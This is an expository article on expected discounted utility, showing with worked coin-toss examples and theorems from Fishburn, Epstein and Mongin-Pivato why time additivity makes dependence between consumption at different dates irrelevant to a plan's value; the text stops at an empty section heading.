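# Time additivity in expected discounted utility: why dependence between periods of consumption risk does not count

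## Uncertain consumption over time and how expected discounted utility values it

Expected discounted utility is the standard model in economics for valuing uncertain consumption over time. It converts consumption at each date into a utility number, multiplies the numbers for later dates by a factor that is usually below one, adds the results, and averages the sum over all possible outcomes. *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists* (Backus, Routledge and Zin, 2005) describes it as the norm throughout economics, while also presenting the alternatives.

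Because expected discounted utility adds up utility across dates, the value of an uncertain stream depends on how likely each level of consumption is at each date, and not on whether good dates come together or make up for bad ones. A stream with a chance of ten lean years in a row can have the same value as one whose lean years fall at random if, at each date, a lean year is equally likely in both. Economists have worked on models without this property since the 1970s, and more recently have run experiments to see whether people are indifferent to this kind of dependence.

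### Plans as tables

A state of the world is a full description of how uncertain events turn out, and exactly one state occurs. A consumption plan lists what a person consumes in every state at every date, together with the probability of each state. It can be written as a table with a row for each state and a column for each date. Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2020), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, had experimental subjects fill in such a table. A coin toss picked one of two states, the payment dates were one week and nine weeks ahead, and each subject divided a budget of 100 tokens among the four cells. Their notation, c_st for consumption in state s at date t, works for any number of states and dates.

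Suppose consumption at each of two dates is either 100 or 25 dollars a day, with equal probability. Several plans fit this description, because it doesn't specify how consumption at the two dates is related. In the repeated plan, one coin toss determines consumption at both dates, so it is the same at each. In the independent plan, each date has its own toss. In the offsetting plan, one toss again determines both, but consumption is 100 at one date and 25 at the other.

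| Plan | State | Probability | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | heads | 1/2 | 100 | 100 |
| | tails | 1/2 | 25 | 25 |
| Independent | heads, heads | 1/4 | 100 | 100 |
| | heads, tails | 1/4 | 100 | 25 |
| | tails, heads | 1/4 | 25 | 100 |
| | tails, tails | 1/4 | 25 | 25 |
| Offsetting | heads | 1/2 | 100 | 25 |
| | tails | 1/2 | 25 | 100 |

Each row of the table, read from left to right, is a consumption path, showing what the person consumes at each date if that state occurs. Each column, with the probabilities beside it, gives the marginal distribution of consumption at that date, meaning the probabilities of the consumption levels at that date regardless of consumption at the other. All six columns above have the same marginal distribution, 100 or 25 with equal probability. The plans differ in their joint distributions, which give the probabilities of whole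 paths.

| Path | Repeated | Independent | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 100 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 100, then 25 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 25, then 100 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 25, then 25 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Adding joint probabilities gives the marginal distributions. In the independent plan, for instance, the chance of 100 at the first date is 1/4 + 1/4. But the marginal distributions do not determine the joint one. Let q be the probability of 100 at both dates. To keep the marginal distributions unchanged, the probability of 25 at both dates must also be q, and each of the two mixed paths must have probability 1/2 − q. Any q from 0 to 1/2 will do. The correlation between the dates is then 4q − 1, which is 1 in the repeated plan, 0 in the independent plan and −1 in the offsetting plan. The difference is substantial for the person concerned, because the offsetting plan gives a total of 125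 for certain, while the repeated plan gives 200 or 50.

Such a table does not show when the person learns which state has come true. In the independent plan, the second coin could be tossed the day before the second date or a year before the first, and the table would be the same. Macroeconomists therefore often draw an event tree, as Backus and colleagues do, in which each node is a history of events so far and consumption at a node can depend only on that history. Timing does not affect expected discounted utility, so the table is enough for that model. People may care about timing, however, and Lanier and colleagues kept it the same throughout their experiment by resolving all the uncertainty at the end of the session.

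### Expected utility and the dislike of risk

In the seventeenth century, the first scholars of probability valued a gamble at its average payoff, so an even chance of 100 or 25 was worth 62.5. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, recounts how the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer departed from this rule in 1728, arguing that a fortune ten times as large does not bring ten times the satisfaction. As one way to capture this, Cramer suggested valuing a sum of money at its square root.

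Period utility, written u, is a function of this sort that turns consumption at one date into a number. The expected utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. With Cramer's square root, 100 counts as 10 and 25 counts as 5, so an even chance of either has an expected utility of 7.5.

The square root is concave, so each further unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before. From 25 to 62.5 utility rises by about 2.9, and from 62.5 to 100 by only about 2.1. A person with this utility function would therefore rather have 62.5 for sure than an equal chance of 100 or 25. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount she considers as good as the gamble. Here it is 56.25, whose square root, 7.5, is the gamble's expected utility. She would give up as much as 6.25 of average consumption to avoid the risk.

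Economists measure this dislike of risk by relative risk aversion, γ, which equals −c u''(c)/u'(c), where u' is the slope of the utility function and u'' is the rate at which the slope changes. The standard choice is the power function u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ = 1. Its relative risk aversion is the same at every level of consumption, so a person who finds 56.25 as good as an even chance of 100 or 25 also finds 562.5 as good as an even chance of 1,000 or 250. The square root function is the case γ = 1/2, apart from a factor of 2 that doesn't change any ranking. For an even chance of 100 or 25, the certainty equivalent falls from 62.5 at γ = 0 to 56.25 at γ = 1/2, 50 at γ = 1 and 40 at γ = 2.

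### Discounting and substitution between dates

The discount factor, β, is the weight on utility that comes one period later. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write it as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, so a β of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent a period. With square-root utility and β = 0.9, consumption of 100 at the second date contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as consumption of 81 at the first.

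Concavity also matters when there is no risk. Frederick and colleagues note that it works against discounting. Extra consumption is worth less to someone who already has plenty, so concavity gives her a reason to spread consumption out, while discounting gives her a reason to bring it forward. Suppose she has 100 to divide between the two dates and savings earn no interest. With square-root utility and β = 0.9, she does best to consume about 55 at the first date and 45 at the second. Without discounting she would split the sum evenly, and with the same discounting but linear utility she would consume all of it at the first date.

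Interest shifts the balance towards the second date, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures how far. It is the strength with which planned consumption growth responds to the interest rate when there is no risk. Write c_0 and c_1 for consumption at the two dates and r for the interest rate. At the best split, moving a little consumption from the first date to the second can neither gain nor lose utility, which requires

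u'(c_0) = β(1 + r) u'(c_1).

For the power function, whose slope is c^(−γ), this becomes

c_1/c_0 = (β(1 + r))^(1/γ).

The exponent 1/γ is the elasticity. For square-root utility it is 2, so a 1 per cent rise in the gross return 1 + r raises the ratio of later to earlier consumption by about 2 per cent. At γ = 2 the elasticity is 1/2, and the same rise in the return raises the ratio by only about half a per cent. So γ alone determines both how a person feels about gambles and how she feels about uneven consumption paths, and economists have objected to this tie.

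### The two assumptions that the model joins

Put together, the pieces give the value of a consumption plan as

U = Σ_s p_s Σ_t β^t u(c_st),

where p_s is the probability of state s and t counts the dates from 0. The inner sum runs along a row of the table and the outer one averages over the rows. Apart from the plan itself, the only ingredients are β and u. When all payments fall on one date, as Lanier and colleagues point out, the formula reduces to expected utility, and when nothing is uncertain it reduces to a discounted sum of utilities. It also gives the repeated, independent and offsetting plans the same value, whatever u and β may be.

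The formula rests on two separate assumptions. Expected utility is an assumption about states. It requires a person to assign a number V(c_0, c_1) to each whole consumption path and rank plans by the average of V. It does not restrict how V combines consumption at the two dates. Someone who cares only about the worse of her two dates could set V equal to the smaller of u(c_0) and u(c_1) and still maximise expected utility.

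Time additivity assumes that the value of consumption over two dates is the discounted sum of the utility at each date, V(c_0, c_1) = u(c_0) + βu(c_1). This restricts preferences even when nothing is uncertain. Frederick and colleagues observe that it excludes any preference for the shape of a life in itself, so a steady path of utility and one that rises and falls sharply are equally good if their discounted sums are equal.

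One can also keep the sum over dates but give up expected utility over consumption paths. Epstein's *Behavior under risk* describes such a formula, which Selden and Stux proposed in 1978. It replaces each date's uncertain consumption with its certainty equivalent, then adds up the discounted utilities of these equivalents. The function used to calculate the certainty equivalents can differ from the one used in the sum.

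### Where the assumptions came from

The discounted sum goes back to a short article that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. The article does not deal with risk, and its main subject was measuring utility rather than choice over time. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), Samuelson wanted a scale on which differences in utility have meaning. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spreads the spending over a period at a known interest rate. If she maximises a discounted total of momentary utilities, an observer can infer the shape of her utility function from her spending. Samuelson needed additivity for this calculation, but he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a total.

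Daniel Bernoulli gave expected utility its classic statement in 1738, but according to Moscati, few economists still supported it by the early 1940s. Support began to recover when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* of 1944, derived it from conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. The key condition is independence, which the book never states openly, as Fishburn and Wakker show in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. It was implicit in how von Neumann and Morgenstern set up their mathematics, and other writers spelled it out around 1950.

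Independence concerns rows of the table that two plans have in common. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with a race between three horses. Two gambles both pay 3 if the first horse wins. One pays 0 if the second horse wins and 7 if the third wins, while the other pays 1 and 5. A person who prefers one gamble should still prefer it when the common payment rises from 3 to 4, because that payment gives her no reason to choose either one. The same condition also applies to columns. If two consumption paths give the same amount at some date, the choice between them should not depend on that amount. The two conditions are mathematically identical. The condition on columns has its full strength only with three or more dates.

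The case for the condition on rows is much better than the case for the condition on columns. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended theirs by noting that the outcomes of a gamble exclude one another. A person never gets both, so one cannot make the other more or less enjoyable, as a left shoe does for a right one. The argument won over Samuelson, whom Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, describes as a severe critic of the theory at first. (Many people break the condition all the same, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed with examples from 1952 onwards.)

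Only one outcome of a gamble occurs, but a person eats dinner both tonight and tomorrow. Frederick and colleagues give the example of a diner choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Additivity requires that her choice not depend on whether she had Italian food the night before or expects to have it the night after. In the same 1952 article in which he endorsed independence for gambles, Samuelson remarked that the wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow could well affect how he traded wine against milk today. Tjalling Koopmans, who derived the discounted sum from conditions on preferences in 1960, could find no clear reason why goods should not complement each other across periods.

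## Why only the distribution at each date matters

A consumption plan can be written as a table with a row for each possible outcome and a column for each date. The formula for expected discounted utility adds the discounted utilities in each row, then takes the probability-weighted average of the row totals. Averaging the discounted utilities in each column first, then adding those averages, gives the same number. The second calculation doesn't depend on which entries in different columns occur together, so dependence between dates cannot affect the result.

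### The derivation

The derivation starts from the formula

U = Σ_s p_s Σ_t β^t u(c_st).

With finitely many states and dates, this is a finite sum of terms p_s β^t u(c_st), one for each cell of the table, and the order of addition makes no difference. Collecting the terms date by date gives

U = Σ_t β^t Σ_s p_s u(c_st).

The inner sum is now the expected utility of consumption at date t alone. States that give the same consumption at that date contribute the same utility, so one can pool them. Let P_t(x) be the total probability of the states in which consumption at date t equals x. Then

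U = Σ_t β^t Σ_x P_t(x) u(x).

The numbers P_t(x) are the marginal distribution at date t, and no joint probability remains in the formula. If consumption can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the inner sum:

U = Σ_t β^t ∫ u(x) dF_t(x),

where F_t(x) is the probability that consumption at date t is at most x.

The argument holds whether or not consumption at different dates is independent, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations under any dependence. The variance of a sum, by contrast, includes a covariance term. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) recalls a known result that the expectation is the only statistic of its kind that adds up for every pair of random variables. Others, such as (1/θ) log E[exp(θX)], add up only when the variables are independent. This one does so because the expectation of a product then splits into a product of expectations.

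Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, describe the two procedures as different orders of aggregation. One replaces the risk at each date with a certainty equivalent and then combines the dates, which discards the dependence between them. The other values each whole path and then evaluates the gamble over paths, so it can respond to the dependence. Under expected discounted utility both orders give the same value, so the dependence has no effect under either.

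Lanier and colleagues call a person correlation neutral if they are indifferent between any two plans whose marginal distributions match at every date.

### Plans without a last date

Many economic models have no final date, and exchanging the sum and the expectation then requires a condition. If period utility is never negative, as with the square root, the running total never falls as dates are added, so the exchange is valid by the monotone convergence theorem, stated in UC Santa Cruz's *Convergence theorems for expectations* (2017). If period utility is never positive, as with the power function when γ is above 1, the same theorem applies with the signs reversed. For a function that takes both signs, such as the logarithm, the exchange is valid if Σ_t β^t E|u(c_t)| is finite, by PlanetMath's *criterion for interchanging summation and integration*. This sum is finite whenever β is below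 1 and consumption stays between two fixed positive levels. It depends only on the marginal distributions, so if it is finite for one plan, it is finite for every plan with the same marginal distributions.

Without any such condition the exchange can fail. Suppose a person starts with a discounted utility of 1, and a fair coin determines her utility at each later date until it first lands tails. Heads doubles her accumulated total. Tails reduces it to zero, and her utility is zero at every date after that. The expected change at every later date is zero, so adding up date by date gives 1. But with probability 1 tails eventually comes up and leaves her total at zero. The example needs utility with no upper or lower bound, which applied models usually rule out.

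The result ordinarily holds however long the horizon. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the example of a new employee who will spend her daily wage each day for the rest of her life. Her boss offers to flip one coin on the first morning to set her wage for life at 10,000 dollars or 1 dollar a day, or to flip a coin every morning to set that day's wage at one of the same two amounts. If ū is the average of u(10,000) and u(1), and the first working day is one period away, both offers are worth βū/(1 − β). An employee who strictly prefers one of them, as most people presumably would, is therefore not maximising expected discounted utility for any u and β.

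### The three plans valued

With square-root utility and β = 0.9, the lifetime utility of each consumption path in the running example is the discounted sum of utilities along that path. The table shows the probability of each path under the repeated, independent and offsetting plans.

| Path | Lifetime utility | Repeated | Independent | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 100 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
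| 100, then 25 | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 25, then 100 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 25, then 25 | 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Mean | | 14.25 | 14.25 | 14.25 |
| Standard deviation | | 4.75 | 3.36 | 0.25 |

Working by columns gives an expected utility of 7.5 at each date, so mean discounted utility is 7.5 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 14.25. A person with these preferences would accept a guaranteed 56.25 a day at both dates in exchange for any of the plans.

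The repeated and offsetting plans do differ in the spread of lifetime utility. She ends up with 19 or 9.5 in the repeated plan and with 14.5 or 14 in the offsetting plan. The variance of lifetime utility is about 11.31 + 11.25 × r, where r is the correlation between the dates, so it rises with the dependence between them. Expected discounted utility gives this variance no weight. All the dislike of risk is in the curvature of u, which applies to one date at a time, so *Dynamic Programming* describes such a person as risk-neutral in future utility. Whether people are actually indifferent to the spread is an empirical question.

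The same holds for every plan with these marginal distributions. If q is again the probability of 100 at both dates, the value of the plan is

14.25 + q(19 + 9.5 − 14.5 − 14),

and the bracket is zero. Additivity makes it zero, because a good second date adds 4.5 to lifetime utility whether the first date was good or bad. For the person who cares only about the worse of her two dates, and so values a path at the smaller of the two square roots, a good second date adds 5 after a good first date and nothing after a bad one. She values the repeated plan at 7.5, the independent plan at 6.25 and the offsetting plan at 5.

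### What the proof uses and what it leaves open

The derivation used little more than the sum over dates and the average over states. The discount rate need not be constant, since any fixed weights w_t can replace β^t, and period utility can differ across dates. With a separate function u_t for each date, the value is Σ_t w_t E[u_t(c_t)], which still depends only on the marginal distributions. *Time consistent portfolio management* (2010) uses a formula of this more general type. Its investor has a discount function that need not correspond to a constant rate, and has different utility functions for consumption, for wealth at the end of the plan and for the wealth she leaves if she dies early.

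The result does not depend on concave utility either. With linear utility, the four paths in the table are worth 190, 122.5, 115 and 47.5, and each plan is worth 118.75. Someone with convex utility, who likes risk at each date, is also indifferent between the three plans. Correlation neutrality is therefore separate from risk aversion, and no value of γ will make someone with additive utility avoid the repeated plan.

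The weights have to be fixed in advance. In *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions* (2026), discount factors, asset returns, income and borrowing limits are all random and may depend on one another. Expected utility can still be calculated date by date, but the term for date t becomes E[w_t u(c_t)], which depends on the joint distribution of the weight and consumption at that date. Suppose the weight on the second date in the running example is 1 or 0.8 with equal probability. The second date contributes 7 to expected utility if the high weight occurs with consumption of 100, 6.5 if it occurs with consumption of 25, and 6.75 if the weight and consumption are independent. A random weight can also depend on earlier events, including consumption at earlier dates, in which case dependence between dates can affect the value.

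The result also requires each utility to be weighted by its actual probability. Many descriptive theories of choice instead allow people to overweight or underweight probabilities. Rohde and Yu show what follows when someone adds discounted utilities along each path but then applies a weighting function w to the cumulative probabilities, starting from the best path. If w(p) = p², which underweights the chance of doing well, the lifetime utilities in the table above make the repeated plan worth 11.88, the independent plan 12.44 and the offsetting plan 14.13. This person's utility is additive over time, but dependence still affects her choices because the weighted average of a sum no longer equals the sum of the weighted averages.

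### Income, returns and consumption

The result concerns dependence between consumption at different dates. Dependence between income at different dates can still matter, because it affects which consumption plans people can reach by saving and borrowing.

Suppose the amounts in the running example are income, the person can save or borrow at no interest, and the coin falls before she decides how much to consume at the first date. If income is offsetting, she has 125 in total whichever way the coin falls. She consumes about 69 at the first date and 56 at the second, for certain, and her lifetime utility is 15.04. If income is repeated, she has either 200 or 50 in total, and saving or borrowing can do little about this risk.

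| Income | Value if she must consume her income | Value if she can save and borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 14.25 | 14.27 |
| Independent, second coin tossed at the second date | 14.25 | 14.41 |
| Independent, both coins tossed before the first date | 14.25 | 14.66 |
| Offsetting | 14.25 | 15.04 |

All the numbers in the table come from the same additive formula. The numbers in the last column differ because the marginal distributions of the consumption she chooses change from case to case, even though those of income are the same in every case.

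The two middle rows show that early news about income is valuable too. If she knows both incomes at the start, she can plan for them, which raises the value from 14.41 to 14.66. Epstein distinguishes this planning advantage from the psychological costs and benefits of knowing one's future consumption early. Expected discounted utility includes the planning advantage but not the psychological effects. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, make the same distinction between consumption risk and income risk.

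Risk to later income also changes how much a person saves now. With independent incomes and a first income of 100, she saves about 18. If her second income were certain to be 62.5, its average, she would save about 10. Economists call the difference precautionary saving. In 1990 Miles Kimball introduced absolute prudence, −u'''/u'', as an index of its strength, and *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions* cites his work on one of the ways income risk shapes consumption.

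Asset returns work in the same way. In the problem Kubler and colleagues study, a person divides her wealth between consumption and risky assets at each date, so the distribution of returns determines which consumption plans are available to her. Suppose she invests 100 for two periods and consumes everything at the end. In each period the investment doubles or halves with equal probability. If the second return always repeats the first, she ends with 400 or 25. If it always reverses the first, she ends with 100 for certain. If the returns are independent, she ends with 400, 100 or 25 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Dependence between the returns changes the marginal distribution of her consumption at the last date and can therefore affect her expected utility.

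Which pattern she prefers depends on u. With square-root utility, repeated returns are worth a certain 156.25, more than the sure 100, because compounding raises the average to 212.5. With γ = 2, they are worth only 47. With logarithmic utility, all three patterns are worth 100.

### Persistent shocks

Persistence is the degree to which a shock to consumption, or to its growth, lasts into later periods. It can matter in the additive model, though people often describe the result as meaning that it doesn't. In most models, a more persistent shock spreads out the marginal distributions of consumption at later dates, which changes expected discounted utility.

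Suppose consumption is 100 on average and a coin toss at each date moves it up or down by 10. If the shocks are temporary, consumption is 90 or 110 at every date. If they are permanent, consumption follows a random walk, and each shock adds to the ones before it. Consumption is then 80, 100 or 120 after two tosses and anywhere from 10 to 190 after nine, when its standard deviation is 30, compared with 10 for temporary shocks. Under expected discounted utility, a person with concave utility prefers the temporary shocks only because they make consumption at later dates less risky.

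To see what happens when only the dependence changes, one needs a process whose marginal distributions stay put. The usual choice is the autoregressive process

x_(t+1) = ρ x_t + σ W_(t+1),

where x_t might be the percentage gap between consumption and its normal level, W is a new standard normal shock at each date, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures persistence. In the long run x has a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − ρ²). *Dynamic Programming* uses ρ = 0.96 and σ = 0.1 in one of its numerical examples, which makes the long-run standard deviation about 0.36. With ρ = 0 it would be 0.1. So raising ρ while leaving σ alone, which is what many comparisons do, makes consumption at a typical date more than three times as variable.

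For a clean comparison, σ must fall to 0.028 when ρ, the correlation between neighbouring dates, rises from 0 to 0.96. If x also starts from a random draw from its long-run distribution, its standard deviation is 0.1 at every date in both cases. Expected discounted utility is then the same for both processes, for any u and any β, although consumption has brief ups and downs when ρ is 0 and long good and bad spells when ρ is 0.96.

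The random start matters because once the person knows her position today, the two processes have different marginal distributions at later dates. With ρ = 0.96, a good position today makes good positions likely for many dates to come. Suppose period utility is x and β is 0.95. A starting position of x_0 is then worth x_0/(1 − βρ), which is x_0 without persistence and about 11.4 x_0 with ρ = 0.96. She therefore prefers persistence if she is doing well today and no persistence if she is doing badly. Before she knows her position, the expected value is zero in both processes.

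### Dependence within a date

If period utility depends on something besides consumption, dependence between dates still does not affect expected utility, but dependence between the variables within a date can. In the standard example, the second variable is health. If utility at a date is √c × h, where h is 1 in good health and 0.5 in poor health, and consumption (100 or 25) and health are each high or low with equal probability, then expected utility at that date is 6.25 if high consumption comes with good health, 5 if it comes with poor health, and 5.625 if the two are independent. The relevant marginal distribution is therefore the joint distribution of c and h at that date. Separate distributions for consumption and health would be enough only if utility were the sum of a term for each.

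Expected utility also depends on survival, because consumption at a date counts only if the person is alive. *Time consistent portfolio management* assumes that the time of death is independent of stock market risk, which simplifies the formula for expected utility. If people tended to die when markets were low, the calculation would need the joint distribution of survival and consumption at each date.

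Dependence between dates matters again when utility includes habits. If today's utility depends on yesterday's consumption as well as today's, the term for today is E[u(c_t, c_(t−1))], which depends on the joint distribution of consumption at the two dates. The model still adds up terms over time, but each term now depends on consumption at two dates.

### When the person learns the outcome

In the model, a person is indifferent to when they learn the outcome of a consumption risk, provided their consumption stays the same. This indifference follows from expected utility and does not depend on additivity.

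Suppose a person ranks plans by the average of V, where V can be any function of the whole consumption path, and she learns something about her path early. Her expected utility after the news depends on what she learns, but by the law of iterated expectations, its average over all possible news equals her expected utility before the news. She therefore doesn't care when she finds out, even if her utility isn't additive and she cares about dependence between dates. For example, take the person who cares only about the worse of her two dates, and give her the independent plan. If she learns only the first coin in advance, her expected utility is 7.5 after heads and 5 after tails, which averages 6.25. If she learns both coins in advance, her utility is 10 in one case out of four and 5 in the other three, which also averages 6.25.

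Someone who cares when uncertainty resolves therefore violates expected utility over consumption paths. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave conditions on such preferences and showed that no single utility function on the vector of payoffs can represent them. Kubler and colleagues cite a corollary in that article for the converse, that indifference to timing implies expected utility within the class of preferences Kreps and Porteus describe.

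Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, use three consumption programmes to separate indifference to dependence between periods from indifference to when results are revealed. All three start with the same known consumption. In the first, one coin toss at date 1 sets consumption permanently at a high or low level. The second has a separate toss for each later period, but reveals all the results at date 1. The third has the same separate tosses, but reveals each result only when its period arrives. Additive utility ranks all three equally. Indifference between the first and second requires additivity, because they differ in dependence. The second and third differ only in when the results are revealed, so expected utility is enough for indifference between them.

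Duffie and Epstein do not find indifference compelling, either between separate tosses and a single toss or between learning the outcome early and late. A person may prefer separate tosses for diversification, or the single toss because they dislike fluctuating consumption. Epstein suggests that a nervous person may want to know early and that someone who enjoys surprises may want to wait.

Everyday examples tend to mix dependence between periods with the timing of when uncertainty is resolved. The employee whose boss offers one coin toss on the first morning or a new toss every morning is choosing between Duffie and Epstein's first programme and their third, which differ in both respects. If she strictly prefers the daily toss, expected discounted utility is wrong about her, but her choice alone doesn't show whether she cares about dependence, timing or both. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation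 Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) uses nearly the same pair of gambles and points out that the two considerations can favour different gambles. With a single toss, the person learns everything about her future at once, while repeated tosses let good periods make up for bad ones.

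## What must be assumed for dependence not to matter

Additive utility makes a person indifferent to dependence between consumption at different dates. Conversely, if someone who maximises expected utility over whole consumption paths is indifferent to this dependence, her utility must be a sum with one term for each date. A few coin-toss gambles are enough to prove this.

### From indifference to a sum

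Let V(a, b) be a consumer's utility from consuming a at the first date and b at the second, where V can be any function. She can choose between two gambles, each decided by a fair coin toss.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | a, then b | a′, then b′ |
| Swapped | a, then b′ | a′, then b |

Both gambles give a or a′ at the first date and b or b′ at the second, with equal probability, so they differ only in dependence. If she is indifferent between them, their expected utilities are equal, and doubling both sides gives

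V(a, b) + V(a′, b′) = V(a, b′) + V(a′, b).

Now suppose she is indifferent whatever the four amounts are. Fix a′ at some reference level r and b′ at some reference level s. Then

V(a, b) = V(a, s) + [V(r, b) − V(r, s)].

The first term depends only on a and the bracket depends only on b, so V is a sum over dates.

The person who cares only about the worse of her two dates fails this test. With square-root utility and both reference levels at 25, the right-hand side for the path (100, 100) is 5 + 5 − 5 = 5, but she values that path at 10. The gap of 5 is twice the 2.5 by which she prefers the repeated plan to the offsetting plan.

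Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, extended the result to any number of variables. He defined the variables as independent when the person is indifferent between special pairs of gambles, and showed that V is then a sum. The proof does not require V to be continuous or differentiable, and the variables can be of any kind. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, identifies which pairs are enough. If any combination of levels at the n dates is possible, then V(x_1, …, x_n) = v_1(x_1) + … + v_n(x_n) if and only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that have the same marginal distributions and give every path a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1.

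The proof removes one date at a time. With three dates and a reference path (r, s, t), compare an even chance of (a, b, c) or (r, s, t) with an even chance of (a, b, t) or (r, s, c). The marginal distributions match, so

V(a, b, c) = V(a, b, t) + V(r, s, c) − V(r, s, t).

The third date now has a separate term. Applying the same step to V(a, b, t) separates the second date from the first, and separating all n dates takes n − 1 steps. Someone who is indifferent over coin tosses must therefore be indifferent between any two plans with the same marginal distributions, however complicated the dependence between dates.

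When some consumption paths are impossible, comparing 50-50 gambles may not be enough to establish additive utility. Suppose there are three consumption levels and a contract allows only the paths (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1). No two of these can swap their second-date levels and produce a different pair of allowed paths, so 50-50 gambles cannot test additivity here. The test requires comparing a gamble with equal chances of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) to one with equal chances of (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). For two dates, Fishburn proves that indifference between all gambles with matching marginal distributions is enough for additive utility even when some paths are impossible.

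He did not think the condition plausible for income over time. In his example, one gamble gives an even chance of 5,000 dollars in each of two years or 100,000 dollars in each. The other gives an even chance of 5,000 dollars and then 100,000, or the reverse. He suspected that many people would prefer the second gamble. He thought indifference more reasonable when the variables differ in kind, but consumption is the same kind of variable at both dates.

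### Why stationarity is not enough

Fishburn's theorem gives each date its own function v_t. Two further conditions turn these into β^t u. If the person ranks gambles at a single date the same way whatever the date, the functions are multiples of a single u. If her ranking of two plans also stays the same when both are moved by one date and the same gamble fills the vacant date, the multiples form a geometric sequence. This second condition is called stationarity. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) uses a version of it for consumption without risk and lists it separately from the absence of complementarity between periods.

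Stationarity cannot replace the indifference condition, however. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, considers a person who maximises expected utility over infinite consumption streams. Her ranking of two risky streams does not change if both are delayed by one period and she consumes a particular sure amount first. Her ranking of risky futures also does not depend on the known level of consumption today.

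It follows that, for any sure c_0, the functions V(c_0, ·) and V(·) rank all gambles over the future alike. Two expected-utility functions that do so can differ only in scale and origin. For each c_0 there are therefore numbers u(c_0) and b(c_0) such that

V(c_0, c_1, c_2, …) = u(c_0) + b(c_0) V(c_1, c_2, …).

The discount factor b(c_0) can depend on consumption and must lie between 0 and 1. If it were above 1 for some amount, repeatedly putting that amount in front of two streams would make the gap between their utilities grow without limit, but V is bounded. Epstein therefore derives impatience from the other conditions instead of assuming it.

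The additive model is the special case in which b is constant. If b varies with consumption, dependence matters. Suppose there are two dates, period utility is the square root of consumption, and b is 0.8 after consumption of 100 and 0.9 after consumption of 25. The repeated plan is then worth 13.75, the independent plan 13.875 and the offsetting plan 14. She discounts the future more when she consumes more, so high consumption at the second date is worth less to her after high consumption at the first. Epstein also assumes that b falls as consumption rises. He concedes that the opposite assumption seems just as reasonable at first, but shows that his helps an economy settle into a stable long-run pattern.

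To recover additivity, he also needs to assume that her ranking of gambles over the first two dates does not depend on known consumption at later dates. Assuming this only for the first date is not enough, because b could still be a linear function of u.

With a fixed last date, even such conditions can fail to make dependence irrelevant. Take V(c_0, c_1) = √c_0 × √c_1. A known amount at one date only multiplies the utility of consumption at the other, so it never changes how she ranks gambles there. Yet the repeated plan is worth 62.5 and the offsetting plan 50. Epstein notes that no such multiplicative function fits his conditions when the horizon is infinite.

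### Rows and columns together

These results assume expected utility, but Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, assume neither expected utility nor a sum over dates. Their result on rankings of tables of numbers applies to consumption plans, with states as rows and dates as columns.

There are three main conditions. A consumption plan can be written as a table with a row for each state and a column for each date. Separability across states means that each state has a ranking of consumption paths, and if two plans differ in only one row, the plan with the better path in that row is better. Separability across dates means the same for columns, with a ranking of gambles at each date that does not depend on what happens at other dates. Monotonicity means that more consumption in any one cell, with the rest of the table unchanged, makes a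 plan better.

With continuity and some technical conditions on the set of available plans, the value of a plan must be a sum over cells, with a separate function for each cell. If the ranking of paths is also the same in every state and the ranking of gambles is the same at every date, the value is

Σ_s Σ_t p_s w_t u(c_st).

The weights p_s behave like probabilities, although we did not assume any probabilities. Stationarity and a preference for having good things earlier then imply that the weights w_t are successive powers of a discount factor.

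The result is surprising because the conditions on rows and columns each look mild. Together they are strong because every row shares a cell with every column. A group of cells is separable if the ranking of ways to fill it does not depend on what is in the other cells. W. M. Gorman proved that when two separable groups overlap, their union and intersection are also separable, under mild conditions. Applying his theorem repeatedly shows that every group of cells is separable, and an earlier theorem by Gérard Debreu then implies that a sum with one term per cell can represent the ranking.

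Mongin and Pivato point out that the result can serve as a foundation for the additive model or as a reason to reject one of the conditions. Someone who finds expected discounted utility too restrictive has to decide which condition to give up.

### Separability across states

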